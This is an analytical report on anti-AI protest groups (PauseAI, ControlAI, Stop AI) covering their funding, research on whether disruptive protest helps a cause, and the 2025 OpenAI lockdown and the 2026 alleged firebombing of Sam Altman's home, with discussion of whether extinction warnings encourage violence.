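Public opinion outside the US is more favorable to AI. The share of people worldwide who expect AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford data cited by Axios. This makes PauseAI's work harder, because it needs many governments to want a treaty and can't rely on American pessimism to persuade them.

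### Why so few worried people march

In Miller's model, AI progress brings people into the movement. People differ in how much evidence they need before they start worrying about superhuman AI, with most somewhere in the middle, as in a bell curve. As AI improves, more of them see enough evidence to worry.

Polls suggest that changing public opinion explains only a small part of the growth in turnout. According to Axios, YouGov found that the share of Americans with negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years, an increase of about half. Over roughly the same period, London's protests grew about fiftyfold, from about 20 people to about 1,000. The comparison is rough because the countries differ and a negative view of AI is not the same as a fear of superhuman AI. Most of the growth in turnout probably came from better organizing and more dramatic news, which brought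 out people who were already worried.

Telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast takes a few seconds, but marching takes most of a Saturday. One more person in a crowd of 1,000 also makes no visible difference, so each worried person can rationally hope that somebody else will go. Polls that ask whether people are worried also don't measure how much the worry matters to them compared with rent or health care. The Seismic Foundation found that extinction came last among people's worries about AI, which is a particular problem for PauseAI and Stop AI because their protests are mainly about extinction.

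Personal connections also affect who takes part. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All of them believed strongly in the cause. Those who went differed from those who dropped out mainly in having more friends among the participants and more experience of activism. Many people who worry about AI know nobody who protests about it. PauseAI has based its growth plans on this research, and wants each organizer to train others instead of relying on advertising.

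Some people worried about AI have found local campaigns against data centers more useful than protests outside AI companies' offices. Developers canceled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, according to Heatmap Pro figures cited by Axios. A resident who speaks at a county hearing might stop a data center within months, while people marching for a treaty with China will wait much longer for a result and may never learn whether marching helped. The small crowds at San Francisco protests therefore understate opposition to the AI industry as a whole, though they may be a fair measure of how many people will turn out over the risk of extinction.

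### PauseAI's money

In June 2026, PauseAI's leaders wrote that the international body had operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023 and would run out of money in October. They said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned, and could make use of $3.5 million.

The British chapter's staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, Miller writes. The international body had always paid for them but could do so only until the end of June. A few weeks after Miller asked for donations, individuals had given about £5,000, enough for 18 days.

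Neither organization closed. PauseAI UK protested at Downing Street in September and held its largest rally in November, and the Stockholm demonstration followed in December. It is unclear who filled the funding gap, or whether anyone filled all of it. Volunteers can keep protests going for a while after the money for salaries runs out, so the rallies don't prove that the finances are secure.

The September sign-ups should have helped PauseAI's finances, but probably only modestly. If 1% of 20,000 new supporters gave £5 a month, they would bring in £12,000 a year, about an eighth of the British chapter's budget. To raise much more, PauseAI would need far more small donors or a few rich ones.

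Until now the movement has relied on a few rich donors. Its largest funder, the Future of Life Institute, got most of its own money from Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who in 2021 gave it tokens then valued at about $665 million. The Miami Herald reported that PauseAI US gets some of its funding from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of them consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

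### ControlAI and Stop AI

ControlAI has policy advisers in several countries and an office in Washington, and it pays for advertisements and sponsored videos. All this must cost much more than PauseAI's volunteers do. ControlAI's American branch is a 501(c)(4), so federal law doesn't require it to name its donors publicly. Coefficient Giving is unlikely to be one of them, given how harshly ControlAI criticizes it.

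Keeping donors secret is legal and common in Washington, but it is awkward for ControlAI because García Martínez's briefings appeal to legislators who are tired of hearing from lobbyists with a financial interest. A list of ControlAI's donors would let those legislators judge whether its supporters have interests of their own.

Stop AI needs very little money, which makes it hard for a donor to control. Its steel chains and banners are cheap, and the burdens on its members are mostly fines, court dates and, in Kaufmyn's case, a week in jail. Running on so little money may also be one reason the group has stayed so small, since nobody is paid to follow up with people who come to one protest and might come to another.

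### Whether wealthy donors manufactured the opposition

The AI industry has played down the backlash as paranoia spread by "doomers" and complaints from people who don't want a data center next door, according to the Miami Herald. A more serious charge is that the movement is astroturf, a campaign that wealthy backers set up and pay for but that looks like a spontaneous public protest.

Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar have funded some of the established organizations that new activists encounter, though the report doesn't name PauseAI, ControlAI or Stop AI among them. The Center for AI Safety, from which Humans First emerged, has had ties to effective altruism. The Future of Life Institute brought together the coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Without wealthy donors, the movement would have fewer conferences, fewer paid organizers and much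 less professional lobbying.

Donations can help people who are already worried about AI by funding organizations that give them information and contacts. Michael Grayston, a pastor, became worried about an AI companion after hearing about his friend's marriage. He then held an hour-long discussion at his church with the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that receives donations from people with ties to effective altruism. He has since spoken at other churches, written an opinion article and helped draft materials on AI for other religious leaders.

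Others did not need the donors' money. Bart Snyder funded his own campaign in Wolcott, and the issue of copyright drew the Gardners to PauseAI. None of them had been politically active before.

Public worry about AI also doesn't match what one would expect if donors had created it. The donors who care most about AI safety tend to worry about extinction, while the public worries much more about jobs and relationships. The timing is another problem for the theory. Sam Altman and other company leaders were warning about lost jobs and catastrophe on national television and in Congress before most of these groups had an office, and some of the public may have believed them.

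The companies have much more money than their opponents. According to the report in the Miami Herald, the industry is putting hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums, to target politicians who question AI. Even $200 million, the lowest amount that fits that description, is more than 300 times what PauseAI's international body spent in its first three years. The safety groups' donors are still relevant, since other organizations in the field spend far more than PauseAI, but the gap makes it harder to believe that the public turned against AI because critics outspent the industry.

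The astroturf charge is fairly accurate about some of the professional organizations but mostly wrong about the wider opposition. Wealthy donors have a good deal of influence over which demands reach Washington as well-prepared proposals, and they have given more of that help to a superintelligence ban than to farmers' complaints about groundwater. If the donors lost interest, ControlAI would probably have to shrink and PauseAI might go back to being a network of volunteers, but farmers would still object to data centers.

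## Whether breaking the law helps the cause

Stop AI and PauseAI both need far more supporters than they have. Stop AI thinks it can win them by blocking companies' doors, and PauseAI forbids its members to do that.

### What each side should expect to see

Neither group has stated its view as a prediction that a survey could prove wrong, but each view implies one. If Stop AI is right, people who hear about a blockade should become more likely to support a ban on AGI. They might dislike the protesters, but that would do little harm if they came to support the ban. If lawbreaking backfires, the same people should become less likely to support a halt or to join any group that wants one.

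Both groups could also be partly right. The radical flank effect is how a movement's more extreme groups affect support for its moderate ones. It is positive if Stop AI makes PauseAI look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame PauseAI for what Stop AI does. PauseAI's leaders seem to expect a positive effect, since they have written that radical activists make new demands thinkable. If they are right, PauseAI benefits from blockades, provided that other groups carry them out.

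The useful evidence on whether breaking the law helps the cause is how it affects support for the protesters' demand and for the groups that obey the law. News coverage can't settle the question, because everyone expects a blockade to get more of it than a lawful march of the same size.

### Experiments with invented protests

Researchers usually study whether breaking the law helps a cause by having people read about a protest, varying what the protesters do, and asking for opinions. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) describes six such experiments on movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion, with 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. People supported a movement less when its protesters did things like blocking highways or vandalizing property. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause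 itself. They tended to see the extreme actions as immoral, which made them feel less connected to the protesters and less inclined to identify with the movement.

These experiments contradict PauseAI's claim that only violent protests backfire, since blocking a highway is disruptive but not violent. They also support PauseAI's rule better than its own argument does.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) examines how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Each participant read about two groups. The second was always the same moderate group, while the first had either moderate or radical aims and used either peaceful or radical tactics. Among 1,116 people who read about animal rights groups, support for the moderate group was 5.01 on a seven-point scale when the other group was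 peaceful and 5.25 when it used radical tactics. Among 1,656 people who read about climate groups, support was 69.3 out of 100 when the other group was peaceful and 73.2 when it used radical tactics.

Both gains are about a seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would give the moderates a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the other condition about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics had no effect. The radicals' scores fell by much more than the moderates' rose. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals' score fell by 0.95 points, about four times the moderates' gain.

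Only the radicals' tactics had a consistent effect. Radical aims did almost nothing for the moderates, so Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban probably does little to make a pause look moderate. Its blockades are more likely to do so, but the fictional radicals in the experiments behaved far worse than Stop AI. In one experiment they poured animal blood on streets and some advocated violence, and in the other they threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. A retired teacher sitting in front of a closed office may provide much less of a contrast with the moderates.

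*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a larger experiment that included something closer to Stop AI's sit-ins, and its results were worse for Stop AI. In the experiment, 8,001 French people read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. The extreme protests also did not benefit a more moderate group.

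Smaller studies have had differing results. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, who compared a peaceful rally with a blockade in which activists also spray-painted property. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used fake newspaper articles about a British dispute over university catering and an American campaign against fracking.

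| Study | Participants | Disruptive group | Moderate groups or the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | 3,399 | Lost support | Cause lost support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 | Lost support | Moderates gained slightly; wider cause unaffected |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | Lost support | Moderates gained nothing; climate policies lost support |
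| Nylund, in Anthropocene Magazine | 689 | Lost support | No evidence of harm to the movement or the cause |
| Dasch and colleagues | 940 | Lost support in the American experiment | Moderates gained in the British experiment |

A 2025 survey experiment by Joly also found that people disliked obstructive climate protests but did not become significantly less supportive of the protesters' goals. So disruption reliably makes the group responsible less popular, and sometimes makes its cause less popular too. It may help moderates a little. Stop AI most needs more public support for its policy, and nothing in the table suggests that disruption produces it.

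### Just Stop Oil outside the laboratory

People hear about real protest groups repeatedly, rather than once in a questionnaire. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing its gantries. Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a mainstream environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, according to Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*. Markus Ostarek and his colleagues published the research in a journal in 2024.

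A United Nations climate summit was in the news during the same two weeks and may explain much of the rise in support. Better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth the most. On the survey's scales, awareness rose by an average of 0.21 points, and each additional point was associated with 0.09 points more support. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 × 0.09 = 0.019 points, about a third of the total rise of 0.06. Even if this link is entirely causal, the blockades probably gained Friends of the Earth only about one supporter per hundred people.

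Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly less support for climate policies, though the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. There were also weak signs of polarization, with people who already identified with Friends of the Earth becoming more supportive of the policies and others less supportive.

Social Change Lab has a stake in whether disruptive protest works. Its founder, James Özden, worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* lists the Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protest, among the lab's recent donors. But the lab preregistered its analysis and published its data, including results unfavorable to Just Stop Oil.

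Just Stop Oil is probably the best precedent for Stop AI, because it was a small group with one main demand whose members expected arrest. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) studied the group's press coverage and effect on opinion over three years. Just Stop Oil got much more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but only about 14% of the articles that mentioned it also mentioned oil and gas licenses, the subject of its demand. In the paper's July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people, or 7%, could say roughly what it wanted.

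The coverage also got worse as the group became famous. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil stated its demand clearly. In June 2023, only 2 of 34 did, and the Guardian was among the more sympathetic papers. The Daily Mail called the group's members "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles about them.

The number of articles about oil and gas licenses rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. The government was deciding about licenses at the time, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Public support for a ban on new licenses fell that summer, mostly among Conservative voters, and had recovered by early 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments caused the fall, since hardly anyone knew what Just Stop Oil was asking for. They conclude that the group was neither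 effective nor counterproductive in changing opinion, and that nobody can say whether the parties would have acted differently without it. Stop AI therefore claims too much when it credits Just Stop Oil with the end of new licenses.

In July 2024, courts sentenced five Just Stop Oil members to between four and five years in prison. Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI, by comparison, got 14 days. Britain's Conservative government also cited Just Stop Oil to justify stricter protest laws, although police used those laws mainly against Just Stop Oil.

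*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined how coverage of Last Generation, a German group that blocked roads, affected attitudes to the law-abiding Fridays for Future. The researchers had an AI model rate attitudes in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments, and checked samples of its ratings against human judgments. After a month with more coverage of the blockades, articles became more favorable to Fridays for Future, as did comments on left-leaning news sites, while comments on right-leaning sites became more hostile. None of these effects showed up over longer periods.

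That political split should worry anyone who wants a halt to AI. Republicans and Democrats are unusually similar in how concerned they are about AI, and a tactic that divides them would put that shared concern at risk. Simpson and colleagues found no such split among Americans, so the danger may be smaller in the United States.

### The 3.5% rule

Stop AI also relies on Erica Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns very often win once 3.5% of the population takes part. In the United States, with a population of 342 million, that would be about 12 million people, 60,000 times the number who marched in San Francisco in March 2026.

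Chenoweth cautioned in a 2020 paper that the 3.5% rule describes past campaigns for independence or regime change and isn't a law that predicts future ones. The figure refers to the share of the population taking part at a campaign's peak, not to everyone who has signed a petition. At least two movements passed the threshold and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain after 2011. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached it.

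The rule would be weak support for blockades even without these cautions. A movement that can bring out 12 million people is already very popular, and that popularity may explain both its turnout and its success. Chenoweth also compared nonviolent campaigns with armed ones. A lawful march and an illegal sit-in are both nonviolent, so the comparison is a good argument against violence but can't show whether Stop AI or PauseAI has the better method.

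### Research on AI protest itself

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how people react to a blockade of an AI company. Social Change Lab wrote in its Manifund funding proposal that there was virtually no research on how to mobilize people around AI governance. It has since tested a related question, which harms from AI make people want to act.

ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* gives Social Change Lab's own description of the trial, in which 3,467 participants were split at random among 11 arguments about AI. A LessWrong post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports scores from the March 2026 trial on an index of willingness to act:

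| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

In Social Change Lab's research, extinction came last of all the harms tested. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. What worries people most isn't necessarily what gets them to act. Participants were most concerned about AI in warfare, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026).

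*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that messages about extinction did worst, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The two studies got different results for jobs, perhaps because they tested different wordings on different people. The paper suggests that extinction messages do badly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential change hard to imagine, and respond to stories with a victim to rescue, which a story about everyone dying lacks.

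A blockade can only draw attention to a message, and Stop AI's original message is the one least likely to get people to act. The students who occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026 used a similar tactic but talked about jobs, water and money in politics. If anger drives action, it also matters whom people are angry with, and a blockade that inconveniences the public could easily direct that anger at the protesters.

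A cheap experiment could help resolve the dispute over AI blockades. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a blockade of OpenAI, a lawful march or neither, then ask what they think of Stop AI, PauseAI and a treaty. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found, they would need roughly 16 ÷ 0.14², or about 800 people in each of the three groups. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for its message tests. At that price, recruiting 2,400 people would cost about $20,000.

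### How far the findings carry over

At Stop AI's present size, its blockades probably have almost no effect on national opinion in either direction. Most Americans have probably never heard of the group, whereas most Britons knew who Just Stop Oil was. If learning about a blockade raised support for PauseAI by four points, but only 5% of the public learned of it, average support would rise by 0.2 points, too little for most polls to detect. Any backlash would be just as small.

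Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that laboratory experiments show worse results for protesters than field studies do because the experiments capture people's first reaction to an unfamiliar group, and that the annoyance may fade with repetition. If this is right, the experiments may better predict how people react when they first hear of Stop AI, while the survey on Just Stop Oil may better predict how they would react if Stop AI became much more famous.

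Stop AI has mostly blocked the companies it objects to, whereas Just Stop Oil became famous largely by disrupting people who had nothing to do with oil, such as drivers and tennis fans. Targeting companies makes Stop AI much easier to ignore, but it is also easier to defend. Social Change Lab guessed that Just Stop Oil's earlier blockades of oil depots did less harm to support for climate policy because they caused the public less trouble.

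The public may also misunderstand the demand. Many people who had heard of Just Stop Oil didn't know that it wanted to end new drilling licenses, not all use of oil. The name "Stop AI" could likewise lead people to think the group opposes all AI, and a ban on AGI is harder to explain than a ban on drilling licenses. Reporters with little space will probably describe the chain on the door rather than explain the demand.

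The campaigns Chenoweth studied could win when soldiers and officials stopped obeying the government. AI companies depend on different people, mainly their engineers, investors and suppliers, and employees have sometimes forced them to back down. According to Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon drone program, after its workers protested. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, include this among 43 cases of people challenging AI. They found that outcomes depended partly on how tangible the harm was, what the company or institution would lose by giving in, and whether it had an alternative.

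Google could give up one contract and remain essentially the same company, but OpenAI would have to abandon the purpose for which it was founded, over a harm that hasn't happened yet. By those standards, Stop AI has made one of the hardest demands it could, and a blockade that can be cleared in a few minutes with bolt cutters does little to change OpenAI's calculation. Getting engineers to resign or refuse certain work might do more. A blockade could help with that if it made them think, or hurt if it made them defensive, but surveys of the general public can't show which effect it would have.

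### Telling the groups apart

A radical flank can help PauseAI only if people know that PauseAI isn't the group blocking the doors. Someone who thinks one organization runs both the lawful protests and the blockades has no more radical group to compare PauseAI with. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents convince the public that a moderate group and a radical one are the same, the moderate group could benefit less or even be harmed.

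The animal rights experiment can be used to estimate roughly how many people could confuse PauseAI with Stop AI before a Stop AI blockade reduced PauseAI's support. Suppose that after a blockade, people who can tell the groups apart raise their rating of PauseAI by 0.24 points, and people who think PauseAI did it lower theirs by 0.95. If a share q of the people who heard about the blockade is confused, the two effects cancel when 0.24 × (1 − q) = 0.95 × q, which gives q ≈ 0.2. PauseAI would lose support overall if more than about a fifth of them blamed the wrong group. The real figures would differ, since Stop AI's tactics are milder than those in the experiment.

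Confusion on that scale seems quite likely. Social Change Lab itself thinks the positive effect may work best in large movements, where people can more easily distinguish the factions. Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil have very different names, and the first had been well known in Britain for decades. PauseAI and Stop AI have names that mean nearly the same thing, Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI, and a third organization is called Stop the AI Race. A staff member at PauseAI Global, the international body, conceded in 2026 that people already found it "pretty confusing" that PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate. The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home had posted on PauseAI's Discord server, which gave opponents another way to connect lawful campaigners with lawbreakers.

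PauseAI's code of conduct clearly separates lawful from unlawful protest, but few people outside the movement will read it. Publicly condemning Stop AI's blockades would make the difference between the groups more visible, and Simpson and colleagues think this could increase the benefit to moderates. But it would be awkward for PauseAI's leaders, who have written that the movement needs radical activists, and hard to keep up while members of both groups join the same marches.

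## Threats, attacks and the effect of extinction warnings

Stop AI and PauseAI disagree about blocking doors, but both forbid violence. Critics argue that their warnings of extinction encourage it, and often cite two cases. In November 2025, Stop AI told police that one of its founders might be dangerous. Five months later, police arrested a man who had posted on PauseAI's Discord server, and prosecutors accused him of trying to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

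### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

According to members of Stop AI, the group met on Sunday, November 16, 2025, to plan a demonstration, and cofounder Sam Kirchner walked out after arguing with the others about the wording of a message. That evening he demanded that Matthew Hall, whom members had elected leader less than three weeks before, give him access to the group's money. Hall refused, and says Kirchner then punched him several times in the head. Wynd Kaufmyn went to the hospital with Hall but had not seen the alleged assault.

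The next morning, Hall says, Kirchner apologized but complained that the movement was going too slowly. He told Hall that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me", according to Futurism. Members called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what he might do, but nothing came of the call. Stop AI says that Kirchner accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done, and that it was in contact with him until the evening of November 20.

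Just before 4 a.m. on November 21, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Members later found his West Oakland apartment unlocked and empty. He had taken his bicycle but left his laptop and phone. The members contacted the police again and warned the AI companies.

According to WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*, a 911 caller reported shortly before 11 a.m. that a man was threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. A police radio recording included a claim that he might have bought weapons. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside, to take off their badges when they left, and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Later, a senior member of its security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity".

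It is unclear whether Kirchner ever made a specific threat. Goldman reported that callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". Police also issued an internal alert describing him as armed and dangerous. But Stop AI said publicly that it knew of no specific threat and hadn't believed he had a weapon or the means to get one. Hall had feared that Kirchner might buy a weapon, and the group kept him away from its funds. The claim on the police radio may have started as that fear and become more definite as people repeated it.

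No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. Almost everything publicly known about that week comes from colleagues he had fallen out with, and no court has tested their account of the assault. Those colleagues told reporters they were more worried about his health than about public safety.

### The attack on Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI affidavit, gives the federal account of the attack on April 10, 2026. At about 3:37 a.m., Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. At about 5 a.m., he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and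 say he was carrying incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

In the first part, "Your Last Warning", the writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He also listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". The second part discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

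He had been in contact with both protest groups, but only online. PauseAI says he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. One, from December 3, 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The message sounds sinister in light of the attack, but on an activist server it could just as easily have meant ordinary activism, such as emailing a politician.

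Stop AI says he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Both groups say he was never a member.

### The prosecution

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The firearm charge is for the Molotov cocktail, because federal law counts incendiary devices as firearms.

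The state charges are more serious. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists attempted arson, arson of the gate and several explosives offenses. It alleges that the defendant traveled from Texas with a knife, a gun and ammunition. The federal complaint doesn't mention an actual gun.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, says prosecutors have overcharged him by "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). She also described him as autistic and in a mental health crisis at the time (Associated Press, *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, it will be hard to persuade a jury that this was vandalism. The stronger defense is probably that he was too ill to form the intent that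 attempted murder requires. Careful planning doesn't rule that out, since people with psychosis can still make plans.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, according to Newsday. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is a reason to question her, but it's very weak evidence of a conspiracy.

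On July 8, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis but that the defense was not seeking diversion for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had convicted him when the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether the evidence justified a trial.

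### Whether the warnings make violence look justified

Someone who is sure that AI will soon kill everyone may see an attack on the people building it as self-defense. Even a small chance of saving eight billion people can seem to outweigh one person's life. A speaker can lead a listener to this conclusion without mentioning violence.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, is the groups' most persistent critic on this point. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious people looking for a purpose. She cited a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI." Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence but said she was "raising the stakes about doom". Weiss-Blatt also named Eliezer Yudkowsky, who insists that extinction is coming unless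 developers stop. An article on the technology site Techdirt made a similar case after the OpenAI lockdown, calling for more attention to how abstract fears of technology turn into threats against the people who build it.

The argument is strongest against claims that doom is both certain and close. A 99% risk with perhaps a year left makes lawful politics look useless, while a 5% risk over several decades leaves plenty of time for elections and treaties. Stop AI's early material gave the 99% figure without a date, and Kaufmyn spoke of one to three years, so a frightened reader could easily combine the two. The wide range of estimates that PauseAI publishes gives that reader less reason to despair.

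Kirchner seems to have been frightened in this way. Friends said he often talked about AI killing his sister and was under great strain. But he had also said, in an earlier Stop AI press release, that he would find "life not worth living" if AI took over scientific discovery and people's jobs. Those are fears about a future in which everyone survives, so toning down the extinction warnings might not have been enough to reassure him.

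### The campaigners' replies

The groups' first response is that violence is wrong. After the lockdown, PauseAI US said its mission was "to deliver a moral message, never a threat". After the attack on Altman's home, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, said violence and intimidation had "no place in the conversation about the future of AI" (Associated Press, 2026).

Violence would also be a terrible way to stop AI. If OpenAI lost its chief executive, it would appoint another, and its competitors would keep working. PauseAI needs governments to sign a treaty, and few politicians want to look as if they are giving in to a firebomber. Elmore arrived in Washington to lobby Congress and had to answer questions about a suspect she had never worked with. Even someone certain of extinction therefore has a practical reason not to attack anyone, and campaigners could say so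 whenever they describe the danger.

The campaigners also didn't invent the warning. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so Moreno-Gama could have learned from his alleged target that AI might kill everyone. Anyone who holds PauseAI responsible for spreading this idea should explain why the companies aren't responsible too.

Company leaders usually describe a danger they are working to manage, while activists say those leaders are causing it, as Guido Reichstadter did during his hunger strike. The activists' account gives a frightened listener someone to blame. But any campaign against a company has to criticize the people who run it, and unions and opponents of data centers do the same.

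Finally, the groups argue that lawful protest gives frightened people something useful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five coleaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, "to give people something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, the Bath researcher on anti-technology extremism, partly agrees. He says the Luddites, English textile workers of the early 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. He thinks ignoring today's complaints could push a few people toward extremes, but he also thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups.

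The two cases give this argument mixed support. Kirchner had helped found a protest group and still seems to have lost faith in nonviolence, and Moreno-Gama had PauseAI's lawful campaign available to him for two years. But Kirchner's colleagues noticed the change and told the police, which perhaps nobody would have done if he had held the same beliefs alone at home.

### What two cases can show

The cases show that someone in the movement can lose faith in nonviolence and, if the charges are true, that someone who has read its material can carry out an attack. People know about these cases because they made the news, so they can't show how often this happens. They also can't show whether extinction warnings were the cause, because nobody knows what either man would have done without hearing the warnings.

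Attacks are rare, so counting them wouldn't settle the question quickly either. If one attack of a particular kind happens in a year, the long-run average could plausibly be anything from one every 40 years to more than five a year, so a second attack the next year wouldn't prove that the danger was growing.

Executives also face violence over more ordinary grievances, where extinction warnings play no part. In December 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York. Extinction warnings could still make such an attack more likely.

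Research on political violence suggests that extreme beliefs poorly predict who will attack. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko treat radical opinion and radical action as separate, because most people with extreme opinions never act on them, and some attackers don't hold strong opinions. Almost everyone who believes AI will kill humanity will never hurt anyone.

That is reassuring about any one believer but less so about a mass movement. If one in a million people convinced by extinction warnings turned violent because of them, convincing 50 million Americans would lead to about 50 attackers. The rate is invented and the real one could be zero, but the campaigns want to convince people on that scale, so even a tiny effect would matter.

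Mental illness and extinction warnings could both help explain an attack. Emily Corner and Paul Gill found evidence of mental illness in about a third of the lone terrorists they studied, but only about 3% of the members of terrorist groups. Delusions often take their subject from the world around the person, so Moreno-Gama may have been seriously ill and also have chosen Altman because of what he had read about AI. In that case, the warnings would have influenced whom he attacked more than whether he attacked anyone.

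The most useful finding for the groups comes from a study of 119 people who attacked alone. Gill and two colleagues found that almost two-thirds had told family or friends what they intended. Kirchner spoke to Hall, and Moreno-Gama asked Stop AI's forum about discussing violence. Most people who say such things never attack anyone, so a group that reported every remark would send the police too many false alarms. But a moderator who gets a question like Moreno-Gama's could ask why the person wants to know.

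### The groups' safeguards

PauseAI US has volunteers sign its conduct agreement, and it already had strict rules for protests when OpenAI locked down its offices. Organizers check every sign and reject any that shows blood or has words someone could take as a threat, even a figurative one. They consult the authorities and the building's security beforehand, and assign a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear.

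These rules make violence at a PauseAI protest unlikely, but they don't address Weiss-Blatt's complaint. The sign Elmore held in the documentary contains no blood or threats, so it would presumably be allowed. The rules also apply mainly to people who volunteer. Elmore said Moreno-Gama only joined the international body's public Discord server, which is separate from the channels her group uses to organize. Anyone could join that server without being vetted by her group.

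Stop AI's forum enforced a rule against talking about violence, which led Moreno-Gama to stop posting, and nobody there heard from him again. Enforcing such a rule protects the other members and the group's reputation, but it does less to protect a possible target, who would be safer if someone kept talking to the potential attacker.

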